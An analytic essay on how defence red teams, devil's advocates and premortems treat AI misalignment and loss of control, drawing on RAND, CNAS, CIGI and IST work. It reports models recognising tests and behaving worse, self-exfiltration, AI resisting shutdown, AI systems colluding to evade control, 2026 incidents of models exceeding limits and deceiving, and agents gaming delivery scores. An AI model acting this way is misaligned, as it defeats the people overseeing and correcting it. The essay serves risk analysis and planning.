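# Red cells, devil's advocates and premortems as challenges to defence assumptions about the future of AI

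## What red cells, devil's advocates and premortems are

Defence ministries, intelligence agencies and the think tanks around them use red cells, devil's advocacy, premortems and adversary role-play to challenge their own plans and forecasts. Each method assigns someone to disagree, or to see the matter as an opponent would, while there is still time to change course. Armed forces have mostly used these methods on questions such as where an enemy will attack. As they build AI into their plans, they also adopt beliefs about it, which the same methods can challenge.

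One such belief, and an important one, is that the AI systems a force fields will do what their operators intend. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, ordered seven "pace-setting" AI projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) for battle management, from campaign planning to the strike itself. Suppose a headquarters writes a plan in which such agents route supplies and propose targets, and nobody on the staff has asked what happens if the agents pursue something else.

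A devil's advocate on that staff would build the best case for the opposite claim, that the agents will not do what their operators intend, perhaps using test reports that the planners had skimmed. In a premortem, the facilitator would announce that a year has passed and the plan has failed, and everyone would write down why. A logistics officer might write that the agents had kept their delivery scores high by dropping difficult requests. A red cell that writes contrarian analysis would send the commander a short paper, for example on how a headquarters could come to depend on agents it no longer knew how to correct. Officers playing the adversary would ask how they, as a rival's cyber staff, could turn the agents against their owners. Because these officers are looking for enemy action, they could easily miss a system that goes wrong without it.

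### How the methods work

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) describes a red team as a group formed to rigorously analyse and challenge an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions. The ministry thinks a team should have about six people, including both subject experts and good analysts who know nothing about the subject, and a sponsor who is prepared to act on what they find. Such a team has no stake in the plan, but it is slow to set up and the planners may resent it. The 2021 edition therefore places more emphasis on a "red team mindset", in which ordinary staff apply quick versions of the techniques to their own work. This takes less effort, but it loses some of the independence that the ministry puts first in its definition of red teaming.

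American usage is less settled. In *Maximize Your Returns*, Oren (2026) found 61 mentions of red teaming in the Marine Corps' planning manual and ten in the Army's, which runs to more than 400 pages. The Air Force's manual had two paragraphs on red teaming, in which the red team plays the enemy. Oren argues for a team that questions the plan from the start, and that sense of the term is the one that matters for assumptions about AI.

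"Red cell" also has two meanings. The British defence ministry uses the term for a team that takes on the viewpoint, or even the persona, of an adversary or another party whose reaction matters. In American intelligence, it usually brings to mind the CIA's Red Cell, a small unit set up after the attacks of September 2001 to write contrarian papers, which need not represent an enemy's view. Adversary role-play means deciding and acting as an opponent would, given the opponent's aims and information. People can do it in a game without belonging to a standing cell.

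The ministry wants its role-players to sit apart from their own side's staff, so that they know only what the enemy could know. It also wants them to explain the enemy's behaviour by its attitudes, and those attitudes by its conditions, beliefs, motives and values. They need expertise in the adversary's politics, economy, society, armed forces and law, and in the physical constraints it works under. This list is meant for studying a state, and half of it does not obviously apply to an AI system that has escaped its operators' control. Anyone playing such a system would need a different list.

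A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a favoured view, whatever they personally believe. The name comes from the Catholic official who, from 1587, argued against candidates for sainthood. The *Red Team Handbook*, the manual of the US Army's former red-team school, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), has the advocate state the opposite of the favoured position and prove it, first with evidence the planners had but disregarded and then with new evidence. The advocate then returns to the original position and looks for faulty reasons, missing reasons and unstated assumptions.

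Authentic dissent, unlike assigned dissent, comes from a person who actually holds the minority view. The British ministry warns that if staff treat assigned dissent as a formality, they may become more confident in a bad plan because it seems to have passed a test.

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem. Its distinctive feature is that the facilitator starts by telling participants, who already know the plan, that it has failed. Each participant spends several minutes writing down causes alone before anyone speaks. The facilitator then goes round the room taking one idea at a time until there are none left, and nobody may criticise the ideas, even by rolling their eyes. The group then assigns each cause to someone who must change the plan to deal with it, and keeps the list for later review.

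In the British version, the group also asks what led to each immediate cause of failure, then what led to that, and stops when it reaches a decision the commander still controls. In the supply example, the chain might run from units without fuel, to agents that dropped difficult requests, to a scoring rule that counted only completed deliveries, to the officer who approved the rule.

### The mistakes they are meant to correct

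Staffs need such methods because capable people make predictable mistakes. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a guide to analytic techniques, opens with the "mind-set" challenge that analysts must use minds with ordinary human limits to interpret incomplete and ambiguous information about people who may be hiding their intentions.

Four faults come up again and again, and the British ministry has a story for each.

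- Groupthink is the pressure inside a close-knit group to agree. At Enron, executives hid billions of dollars of debt while colleagues came under pressure to ignore it.
- Optimism is the belief that one's own plan will escape the usual troubles. The planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to spend four years and 7 million Australian dollars, and the job took 14 years and 102 million.
- Mirror-imaging is assuming that an opponent thinks as one does oneself. In 1941 American officials knew that Japan's leaders doubted they could win a long war, concluded that Japan would not risk one, and were wrong at Pearl Harbor.
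- An unexamined key assumption is an uncertain claim that a plan depends on and nobody has checked. Early in 1968 US commanders in Vietnam expected the enemy to repeat at Khe Sanh the siege that had beaten the French at Dien Bien Phu, and this is one reason they did not take in the warnings of the Tet Offensive.

Adversary role-play is the natural way to counter mirror-imaging, while premortems mainly counter optimism. The ministry has a simpler method for finding hidden assumptions, which is to read the plan and underline words and phrases like "typically", "generally" and "experience has shown".

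These stories illustrate the faults, but they are poor evidence that the remedies work. The ministry chose cases that ended badly, and neglected warnings are easy to find once the outcome is known. The ministry also sees "a strong argument" that red teaming could have improved Britain's analysis before the Iraq war of 2003. That may be right, but the ministry made this judgement knowing the outcome, and only experiments or careful records of past use could test it.

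### Wargames, break-ins and model testing

In a wargame, players representing opposing sides make decisions that change the course of events. They work within a set of rules, data and procedures, without real forces. This definition comes from the *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) by CART, a research centre at the University at Albany. According to The Forge, a defence education site, the purpose of a wargame in Australian doctrine is to expose flaws in one's own course of action by pitting it against an adversary's.

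A wargame tests a plan against an opponent's moves. It does not usually test the reasoning behind the plan, because much of that reasoning is already built into the rules. If the rules assume that the headquarters' AI agents work as advertised, no enemy move will show that they don't, and the staff can win the game without discovering that the assumption is wrong. UFMCS therefore puts the premortem before the wargame. The two are easy to confuse partly because people used to associate red teaming with wargaming an enemy's course of action, as the U.S. Army (2019) acknowledged in a booklet on the subject.

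Some practitioners would say that this underrates wargames. In CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, Ian Sullivan, who has played the adversary in American games, cites the wargaming expert Ed McGrady's view that a game lets defence professionals break out of stories they have locked themselves into. In Sullivan's example, the American side had to face the possibility that a peer competitor could win. A game can challenge a comfortable belief more forcefully than a memo can. This example is still a story about a rival, though, and whether a game can produce another kind of story depends on whom its designers include.

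"Red team" also covers work that has little to do with plans. Armed Forces Journal's *Don't box in the red team* (2012) mentions teams that specialise in physical intrusion and others that work on computer networks. This is penetration testing, in which people try to break into a building or a system and report the weaknesses they find. AI companies use the same phrase for probing a model, for instance by trying to get it to give dangerous instructions. These testers all examine a system, whereas a planning red team examines the thinking of the people who intend to rely on it. A model can therefore pass thorough testing even though the plan for using it depends on a belief about the model that no tester examined.

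### Misalignment, loss of control and AGI

In 1991 a timing error caused a Patriot missile battery to miss an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts from these machine failures to distinguish them from misalignment. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or operators intended.

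The paper's clearest example is a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things. Making it more capable may only make it better at finding the wrong targets, whereas more capability would help a system that was merely not good enough. CNAS draws a similar contrast in logistics, where an imperfect algorithm wastes some effort but a misaligned one keeps optimising for the wrong thing and can create systematic weaknesses.

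Such a system can arise without any saboteur. Engineers train a neural network rather than writing its behaviour as rules they could later inspect, and it can learn an objective that matched the intended one only during training. CNAS describes an experiment in which an agent learned to run an obstacle course to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right. A military counterpart would be a system trained for tactical success with no regard for escalation. Winning the engagement and keeping the war small might never conflict on a training range, and the fault would then appear only in a crisis.

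Testing is therefore weaker evidence than planners are used to, and it is weaker still when a model suspects it is being tested. In certain misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic inhibited the parts of the model associated with that awareness, the model behaved worse. CNAS concedes that the worst results come from contrived experiments and that behaviour in actual use has so far been milder. It argues that a failure in a contrived setting still limits how much assurance a developer can offer about any other setting.

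Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This is different from misalignment. If staff notice the logistics agents' bad habit and switch them off, the agents were misaligned but the staff kept control. The closest thing to loss of control in the CNAS paper is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to outside computers and runs there independently, so its operators lose most of their means of changing it or shutting it down. Whether that could happen depends on the model's hacking skill, its access and the defences around it. CNAS did not consider it a pressing concern as recently as 2025, but thinks national security agencies may encounter it first because they are the most likely to deploy models with the strongest offensive cyber abilities.

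The paper recommends that agencies run exercises that assume a model is working against its operators, with testers who have the email and code access such a model would have. This is system testing, and like a premortem it starts by assuming that the failure has happened.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, so two forecasts of AGI may be about different things. AI can be misaligned without being AGI, as the targeting system shows, but a more capable misaligned system could do more and would be harder to stop.

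### Rivalry between states, and what the public record can settle

Most defence writing about AI focuses on a different danger, that a rival state will get AI or use it first. This state-rivalry framing treats AI chiefly as a contest between states. The Department of War's strategy memorandum is a clear example. It describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", calls for new commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and sets up a monthly board to waive requirements that cause delays.

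This is reasonable, since dealing with opponents is a defence ministry's job and China's armed forces are working to integrate large language models into their command and intelligence systems. CNAS worries about alignment but still calls the American urgency appropriate. It makes its own case in terms of competition, arguing that the advantage will go to whoever can field systems they can rely on. A single scenario can therefore cover both competition and loss of control. For example, an AI system might escape control because two states were racing.

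The strategy mentions the other danger in one sentence, where the secretary of war tells his commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". This is a key assumption in the strict sense, because it is uncertain and much depends on it, and a devil's advocate could challenge it on several grounds. The unclassified text doesn't estimate either risk or, as CNAS points out, define alignment. The department's AI office elsewhere associates the word with human preferences and values, which is looser than CNAS's question of whether a system pursues its intended objective.

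The central question about these methods as applied to AI is whether participants in contrarian teams, premortems and role-play have raised misalignment or loss of control where mainstream analysis had left them out, or have mostly repeated the picture of rivalry between states. To answer it for a given exercise, we need to know whether loss of control came up, who raised it, whether ordinary analysts were already discussing it at the time, and whether it changed the conclusions.

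Outsiders cannot know whether much of this work has considered loss of control. The Department of War's memorandum has a classified annex with further AI initiatives. In the British scheme, a red team gives its findings to its sponsor in a report or briefing, and the sponsor does not have to publish them. Where no red-cell paper on misalignment is public, one may never have been written, or it may have been kept secret. Published exercises may also differ from secret ones, since think tanks often publish games to persuade people, while commanders want to find out whether a plan will work. The lack of a published case therefore doesn't show that a method has never brought loss of control into the discussion, though one such case is enough to show that it can.

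## What defence analysts already expect of advanced AI

A contrarian paper is useful only if it contains something its readers had not already considered. Defence analysts had considered quite a lot about advanced AI, and by the spring of 2025 at the latest they had considered loss of control.

### RAND's five problems

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces, published a paper on what AGI could mean for national security. On 25 March Mitre took the argument to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. He conceded that nobody knew when AGI would arrive, but thought it plausible enough to plan for. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, lists these:

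- Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one side a decisive advantage, such as a first cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot strike back.
- Systemic shifts. As armed forces adopt AGI, it might change the balance between hiding and finding, or between precision and mass, and favour the states that adapt best.
- Empowered nonexperts. AGI might talk an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous weapon, for instance virulent malware.
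- Artificial entities. AGI might act with enough independence to count as an actor on the world stage.
- Instability. The race for AGI might lead states to misread each other and even to strike first.

Under the fourth heading, Mitre asked the senators to imagine an AGI with advanced programming skills that escapes its confinement and acts across the internet. It might be misaligned, and in the extreme case its objectives would give it a reason to resist being turned off. He used the terms "misaligned" and "loss-of-control", so a defence committee had been given both by that date.

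Of the other four problems, three concern the power of states and one concerns people who misuse AI. Mitre did not rank the five. In a filmed version of the testimony, he also asked the government to prepare contingency plans for events such as a loss of control or a technological surprise that puts China ahead.

Mitre supports the point about AI resisting shutdown by citing the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had testified to a Senate judiciary subcommittee in July 2023. The idea seems to have reached defence analysis from AI research through ordinary citation, without a red cell. Mitre then offered his five problems as a checklist for judging the next National Defense Strategy, so anyone who used it would have had to ask about loss of control, even without a devil's advocate.

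### RAND's eight futures

RAND followed this in July 2025 with eight scenarios, announced in a newsletter item, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) drafted the scenarios from existing literature, tried them out in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They were inspired by assumption-based planning, an older RAND technique for finding the assumptions that could make a plan fail, so this mainstream analysis already borrows from contrarian methods.

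The scenarios fill a grid with two rows and four columns. The rows separate futures in which many actors develop AGI from those in which one actor leads. The columns give the outcome: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something halts it.

| Scenario | What happens | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and deny rivals the chips | State power |
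| 2. Cold War 2 | The United States and China reach rough parity and compete at the edge of war | State power |
| 3. The Wild Frontier | AGI spreads to companies, criminals and many states, and some systems malfunction | Proliferation, with malfunctions |
| 4. The Corked Bottle | A large AI accident leads to a treaty, which both powers evade | AI malfunction |
| 5. The New '90s | The US government controls the leading AGI and decides who benefits | State power |
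| 6. Authoritarian Advantage | AGI suits authoritarian rule, and China's influence grows | State power |
| 7. The AGI Coup | AGI systems coordinate, evade human control and come to dominate world politics | AI escaping control |
| 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing | China fears falling behind for good and takes drastic action, perhaps over Taiwan | State power |

Five of the eight scenarios are mainly about state power and two are about an AI that malfunctions or escapes, while The Wild Frontier falls between the two groups. Even The Corked Bottle soon becomes a story about two governments cheating on a treaty. The AGI Coup is the only scenario in which AI systems become a party with aims of their own.

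Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, so this count doesn't measure what RAND thinks likely. They also warn that interviewing mainly AI experts may have tilted the set towards technical matters. The grid explains much of the count too. Two of its four columns are defined by which side gains, so half the scenarios had to be about state power.

The scenarios also differ in how fully the authors work them out. For Mushroom Cloud Computing they draw on Pearl Harbor, the invasion of Iraq and the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme. For The AGI Coup they set out four assumptions:

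1. Capable AI systems can come to pursue goals that are against human interests.
2. Human oversight and technical safeguards fail to prevent it.
3. The systems can collude.
4. Together they can overthrow existing governments.

They cite some experimental support for the first and third. They decline to describe how such a coup might happen, arguing that human models of regime change are a poor guide to AGI. That is honest, but it gives planners no specific scenario to prepare for.

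Several of the state-power futures also depend on AI that stays under control. Pavel and colleagues say that the first scenario requires developers to make AGI reliable and that the fifth requires success at alignment. In the sixth, they suppose that a dictator could rely on AGI advisers because such systems would be "inherently loyal and presumably truthful". If a devil's advocate reversed this key assumption, the scenario would describe a government that had handed its decisions to a system it could not check, rather than a strong China. Pavel and colleagues come close to this point when they conclude that the difficulty of alignment underlies all eight scenarios.

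Beyond these two publications, RAND ran crisis exercises on AGI, including the "Robot Insurgency" that *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on. Its analysts have also questioned the race itself, for example in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026).

### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, the day after Mitre's testimony, about 30 people met in Ottawa for a day-long discussion of AI and national security. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

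*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), a summary report published by CIGI, describes five scenarios for 2030. In the first, AI progress stalls. In the second, AI short of AGI spreads widely and people gradually lose their role in making decisions. The other three involve artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. Two or more powers might each control an ASI, a single power might control the only one, or one or more ASIs might escape control.

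The hosts built these scenarios from three variables: how fast AI capabilities grow, how reliably people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier. Because control was one of the variables, the scenarios were bound to include a future without it. RAND's grid had no such variable and placed loss of control among the futures that weaken both sides.

The Canadian conclusions also go further than RAND's. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report that participants recommended that no one develop AGI or ASI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. They also recommended agreements between rival powers to keep competition from ending in war.

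This workshop does not prove that a scenario exercise leads officials to think about loss of control, because the participants had received a background paper on the scenarios before they arrived. The CIGI team that co-hosted the day, the Global AI Risks Initiative, exists to reduce global risks from advanced AI, and it selected the scenarios to bring out "largely neglected" dangers. Canadian officials were presented with a rogue superintelligence scenario in March 2025, but the workshop does not show whether any of them would have thought of it unprompted. Outsiders are unlikely to find out, because the meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids attributing remarks to those present.

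### What practitioners told the Institute for Security and Technology

Published scenarios may not match what officials believe. The best public evidence of officials' beliefs is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which was published in September. IST sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, and half of those had ten years' service or more. Nearly half of those with government experience had worked in the defence department, and about a fifth in the intelligence agencies.

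The median forecast among these analysts was 2032 for AGI and 2038 for the step from AGI to superintelligence, although 20 of them thought that step would never happen.

IST asked respondents how likely it was that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents said at least 10 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, with clusters towards both ends, so the median does not represent a shared opinion. Respondents were just as divided on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical.

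Respondents ranked adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, above loss of control among the threats that AI poses to the United States. Misuse was in the top three for 72 per cent of them, followed by automated disinformation for 51 per cent. People gradually ceding agency to AI systems and cybersecurity weaknesses in those systems were each in the top three for 39 per cent.

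Someone who gives AI a one-in-three chance of slipping out of human control may still worry more about an adversary because they expect most such episodes to be small. "Operates outside human control" could cover an agent that runs uncontrolled for an afternoon as well as one that nobody can ever stop. Only 26 per cent of respondents gave a probability of 10 per cent or more to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the probability of extinction below 1 per cent. The wording of the options may matter too, because "gradually ceding agency" describes a slow surrender rather than an escape. IST also showed everyone the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top.

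The leading worry about military uses was that AI would speed up operational decisions beyond what human commanders can follow, and 62 per cent put this in their top three. This is a kind of loss of control that doesn't require a misaligned system, since a perfectly obedient AI could cause it by being too quick.

The sample is far from typical of defence officials. IST recruited respondents through its professional networks and referrals from earlier participants. As a result, 93 per cent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 per cent dealt with AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably over-represents people who consider AI an important policy issue.

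The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was a partner in it. The institute also organised a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Still, the partners planned from the start to ask about loss of control, so we can infer little from its presence in the results about what practitioners would raise unprompted.

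The 33 per cent may well be too high for the wider defence community, because people who work on AI risk probably give higher odds of losing control than a random group of colonels would. The order of the threats is harder to attribute to bias, because the sample put the human adversary first despite leaning towards concern about AI itself. A more typical sample might have done so by a wider margin.

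One of the report's headline findings, given in the foreword by Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, is that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That majority is 61 per cent of only the 56 people who gave concrete answers about both the risk and the level they would accept, which is about 34 people, or fewer than a third of the whole sample.

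In their written answers, respondents complained more that nobody was ready for loss of control than that nobody had thought of it. They saw no threshold or procedure for making a decision when a warning sign appeared. It isn't clear how many felt strongly about this, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in one place that "most" treated misalignment and the erosion of oversight as neglected risks, and in another that "a smaller but insistent group" raised them.

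The respondents were also less committed to speed than the Department of War, which said in its January strategy that the risk of moving slowly outweighs the risk of imperfect alignment. Thirty-two per cent leaned towards safety, 29 per cent towards speed, and 38 per cent wanted a balance. An argument against the strategy's assumption would therefore be contrarian inside the department but quite ordinary among IST's respondents.

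### What Congress told the Pentagon to study

In December 2025 the U.S. Congress used the annual defence authorisation act to order the Pentagon to prepare for AGI (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to chair a committee made up largely of the services' second-ranking officers and the department's senior civilians.

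Two of the committee's six tasks are wholly about adversaries. It must assess how they might develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and it must analyse the threat from their use of advanced AI and develop ways to counter it. Before the section became law, Jon Harper wrote in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* that lawmakers "had U.S. adversaries in mind".

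Another of the committee's tasks, a strategy for adopting and governing advanced AI, covers human override. For this strategy, the committee must assess AI's effects on commanders, including how they keep oversight and whether people can override AI by technical, policy or other operational means. It must also set out guardrails that preserve appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical" and prevent misuse.

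The question about override nearly covers loss of control, and a determined committee could use it to study that risk in depth. But the section doesn't mention "loss of control" or "misalignment", and the U.S. Congress asked for an analysis of threats from adversaries' AI but not from the department's own. The section also doesn't require a contrarian review, whether by a red team, an assigned dissenter or an outside panel, though the committee is free to arrange one. If it doesn't, the officers who assess the risks of advanced AI will be deputies to the chiefs whose services will field it.

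Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public evidence as of 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee by the 1 April deadline or that the committee had met. They add that this need not mean much, because the act does not require the department to announce either. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget. It requires only quarterly meetings, so the committee may meet three or four times before its report is due. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to the secretary asking for a briefing on the plans. His suggested areas of focus concerned AI competition with China.

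The report is due on 31 January 2027 and may include a classified annex. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part, which will let outsiders check whether the Pentagon treats override as a serious problem or merely lists it, though a classified annex could cover it in more detail.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, several incidents came to light in which frontier AI models went outside the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems, some during tests of their hacking ability. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the models carried out entire hacks without human help, deceived people and secretly colluded on difficult tasks. Safety researchers had thought such behaviour possible in theory. It is still unclear how much of it resulted from badly specified test instructions.

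In response, members of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies signed a letter warning that AI development could outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems.

IST's respondents finished answering on 15 July, six days before the first disclosure that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, so the 33 per cent figure was not a reaction to these events. By the time analysts were writing after August, the news had already reported a model acting outside its test environment. A contrarian who raised only the possibility in September 2026 was therefore repeating something any defence planner could have read.

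### The four-question test

A statement about AI that adds something new in one year can thus be commonplace in another. The four-question test can be applied to any exercise or paper: did loss of control or misalignment appear, who introduced it, was it already in mainstream analysis at that date, and did it change the conclusions?

It matters who introduced the idea of an escaped AI, because the case for these methods is that they bring out what a group has not considered or has not dared to say. If the organisers write an escaped AI into the scenario, the participants will discuss it whatever method they use, so the credit belongs to the organisers. If a logistics officer writes it down unprompted in a premortem, the method deserves much more of the credit. An AI safety researcher who raises it as an invited guest falls somewhere in between, because the organisers chose to invite a person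 with that view and the guest might have said the same at an ordinary meeting.

A scenario from the organisers can still be worth running, because officials who know about a danger in the abstract may never have had to act on it. An exercise can show them that they have no plan. For this reason, the test also covers whether the danger changed a recommendation, a budget or an order.

Loss of control came up at the Ottawa workshop, but the hosts introduced it, and RAND had raised it with senators a day earlier. It clearly influenced the recommendations, since a call to hold back AGI everywhere makes little sense without that concern. The workshop therefore shows what organisers can put on a government's agenda, but it is weak evidence that the method uncovers issues they leave out.

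By the summer of 2025, mainstream analysts had already named loss of control as a risk, and Mitre had asked for plans to deal with it. But Pavel and colleagues did not say how it would happen, and a year later IST's respondents still saw no procedure for acting on a warning. A red cell writing in late 2026 would add nothing by saying that AI might escape control, but it might still tell its commander something new by tracing how a particular headquarters could lose the ability to switch off its own AI agents.

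## Standing contrarian teams and what becomes of their findings

Governments have several times set up standing teams whose job is to doubt what the rest of the organisation believes. Such a team could write a paper tracing how one headquarters could lose the ability to switch off its AI agents, but someone would also have to act on it. Getting anyone to act on these teams' findings has been much harder than setting up the teams.

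William Colby, who ran US intelligence in the mid-1970s, tried to create an official devil's advocate and failed. The CIA set up its Red Cell in September 2001. From 2004 to 2021 the US Army ran a school that produced the *Red Team Handbook* and trained people for red teams at the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that plan and run American wars. Britain's defence ministry has the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge (SONAC). Net assessment means comparing one's own strengths and weaknesses with a rival's over the long term.

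### Colby's devil's advocate

In the CIA's bulletin for 6 October 1973, analysts wrote that a military initiative made little sense for Egypt and would be suicidal for Syria's president. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel that day. Three weeks later William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wrote to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, agreeing with him that the intelligence agencies had failed more because they misinterpreted the facts than because they lacked them. Colby wanted to build in "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus". In their recommendations, his staff remarked that everyone wanted such a mechanism and that the disagreement would be over the details.

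In January 1974 Daniel Graham, the general who served as Colby's deputy for the wider intelligence community, had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Afterwards he asked how to make the role permanent. Among other ideas, he suggested that an advocate write a dissent from each estimate that the agencies had approved unanimously year after year. The drafters would attach the dissent as an annex, labelled as artificial.

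Colby's staff then interviewed the managers who would have to work with an advocate, and in November 1974 reported that most opposed the idea. Some thought disagreement should come early, at the working level, while a branch chief could still change the draft. Others expected an advocate to drift towards extreme positions, since everyone would know he was acting. One senior officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with the opposite view when the agencies had no reason to think it correct.

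That last objection is a good one, and it applies to AI. If a devil's advocate writes only that AI agents might not do what their operators intend, the commander has nothing to decide. She can give him a decision to make by naming the orders that agents should not issue until a person has checked them.

The staff also noticed that managers most readily accepted the versions least likely to affect their work. In February 1975 Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, sent Colby a compromise. The head of the national intelligence officers, who oversaw the main estimates, could appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate for a paper that was unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do great damage if wrong. The advocate would stay with the paper from start to finish and collect the views of other dissenters. In the most serious cases, he and the officer in charge of the paper would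 report to the director in writing.

Wilson's last test can be met even if nobody disagrees with the paper. If a whole headquarters believes that its AI agents will stay under control, for instance, that belief would qualify because the consequences of a mistake would be so serious.

The declassified files contain no decision by Colby on the compromise. In 1982 a CIA review panel recommended trying devil's advocacy on one or two subjects. The CIA did not create a permanent contrarian unit until after another surprise attack, on September 11, 2001.

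### From the task to the finished paper

Around midnight on 12 September 2001, George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, told two senior colleagues that he wanted a group of contrarian thinkers. According to an article quoted at length on the blog Isegoria, he instructed them to "tell me things others don't" and make senior officials uncomfortable. The Red Cell started the next morning. Paul Frandano, who helped lead it for its first four years, saw its job as annoying senior analysts.

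The team at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, began in April 2006 on the orders of Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary. Its charter, which the blog Red Teams quotes from Foreign Policy magazine, was to offer alternative viewpoints, challenge common assumptions and anticipate unintended consequences. SONAC grew out of the Chilcot report of 2016 on Britain's part in the Iraq war. Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023) explains that Chilcot saw a need to build challenge into decisions to protect against groupthink.

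All three teams therefore had a powerful sponsor at the start. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, makes this his first principle. According to a review of the book (NDU Press, 2017), his reason is that a red team does no good when leaders don't intend to listen or want it as cover for a decision they have already made.

The first Red Cell was founded to think about terrorism, but it had no terrorism experts and only one Middle East specialist. Tenet's colleagues picked people for their creativity and way of thinking, including junior and senior CIA analysts, a National Security Agency analyst and a CIA case officer. Richard Shryock, who led the reviews of intelligence failures on Colby's staff, had argued for this kind of choice in 1974. He thought a challenger was valuable more for a different perspective than for knowledge, and that it helped not to have read all the current reporting.

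Outsiders to a subject can still share the assumptions of the people they are challenging. Carmen Medina, a senior CIA analyst, thought the early Red Cell was "way too masculine and way too white" and missed perspectives from the developing world. Likewise, officers who know nothing about AI could join a red team on the subject already convinced that China is the main danger.

Whoever picks the members can decide in advance which way they will dissent. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of US intelligence, and a committee of presidential advisers chose outside "B Teams" to compete with the government's analysts on Soviet strategic forces. Two teams worked quietly on air defence and missile accuracy. The third, led by the historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. It wrote a long report attacking the analysts for underrating the threat, and the report soon leaked.

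In 2005 the commission that investigated the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons criticised the Pipes exercise for only taking a harder line, and asked for contrarian teams that would do more. Work on AI could easily repeat this flaw. A red team that reports that China is further ahead than analysts believe takes a harder line on a danger that already worries defence ministries, but does not question their belief that their own systems will stay under control.

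The British Ministry of Defence's *Announcement of new Director appointed to the Secretary of State’s Office* in May 2022 named an outsider, Rob Johnson, a former soldier who ran a research centre on war at Oxford. He was to have about 25 staff and absorb an older unit that assesses Britain's combat power. By October, about half the posts were filled. Johnson made up the difference with borrowed staff and outside studies, and told his team to find new experts every week.

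Johnson described his working method that month to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee (*Defence concepts and capabilities*, 2022). SONAC works directly for the defence secretary's office and had a "hotline" to him. When the team hit an early obstacle, the minister gave it authority to investigate freely, but colleagues then co-operated and Johnson never had to use that authority. His staff join a programme while its planners are still designing it and ask them, for instance, what they would give up to pay for it, or how China does the same thing. The planners reply, and after what may be several rounds SONAC stands back. It makes observations and sometimes recommendations but can't impose them, and Johnson thought that trying to do the planners' jobs would only make enemies.

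Staff elsewhere in defence can also write "challenge papers" for SONAC, which lets authentic dissenters raise their doubts themselves. An officer who privately distrusts the supply agents, for example, does not have to wait for a red team to pick that subject.

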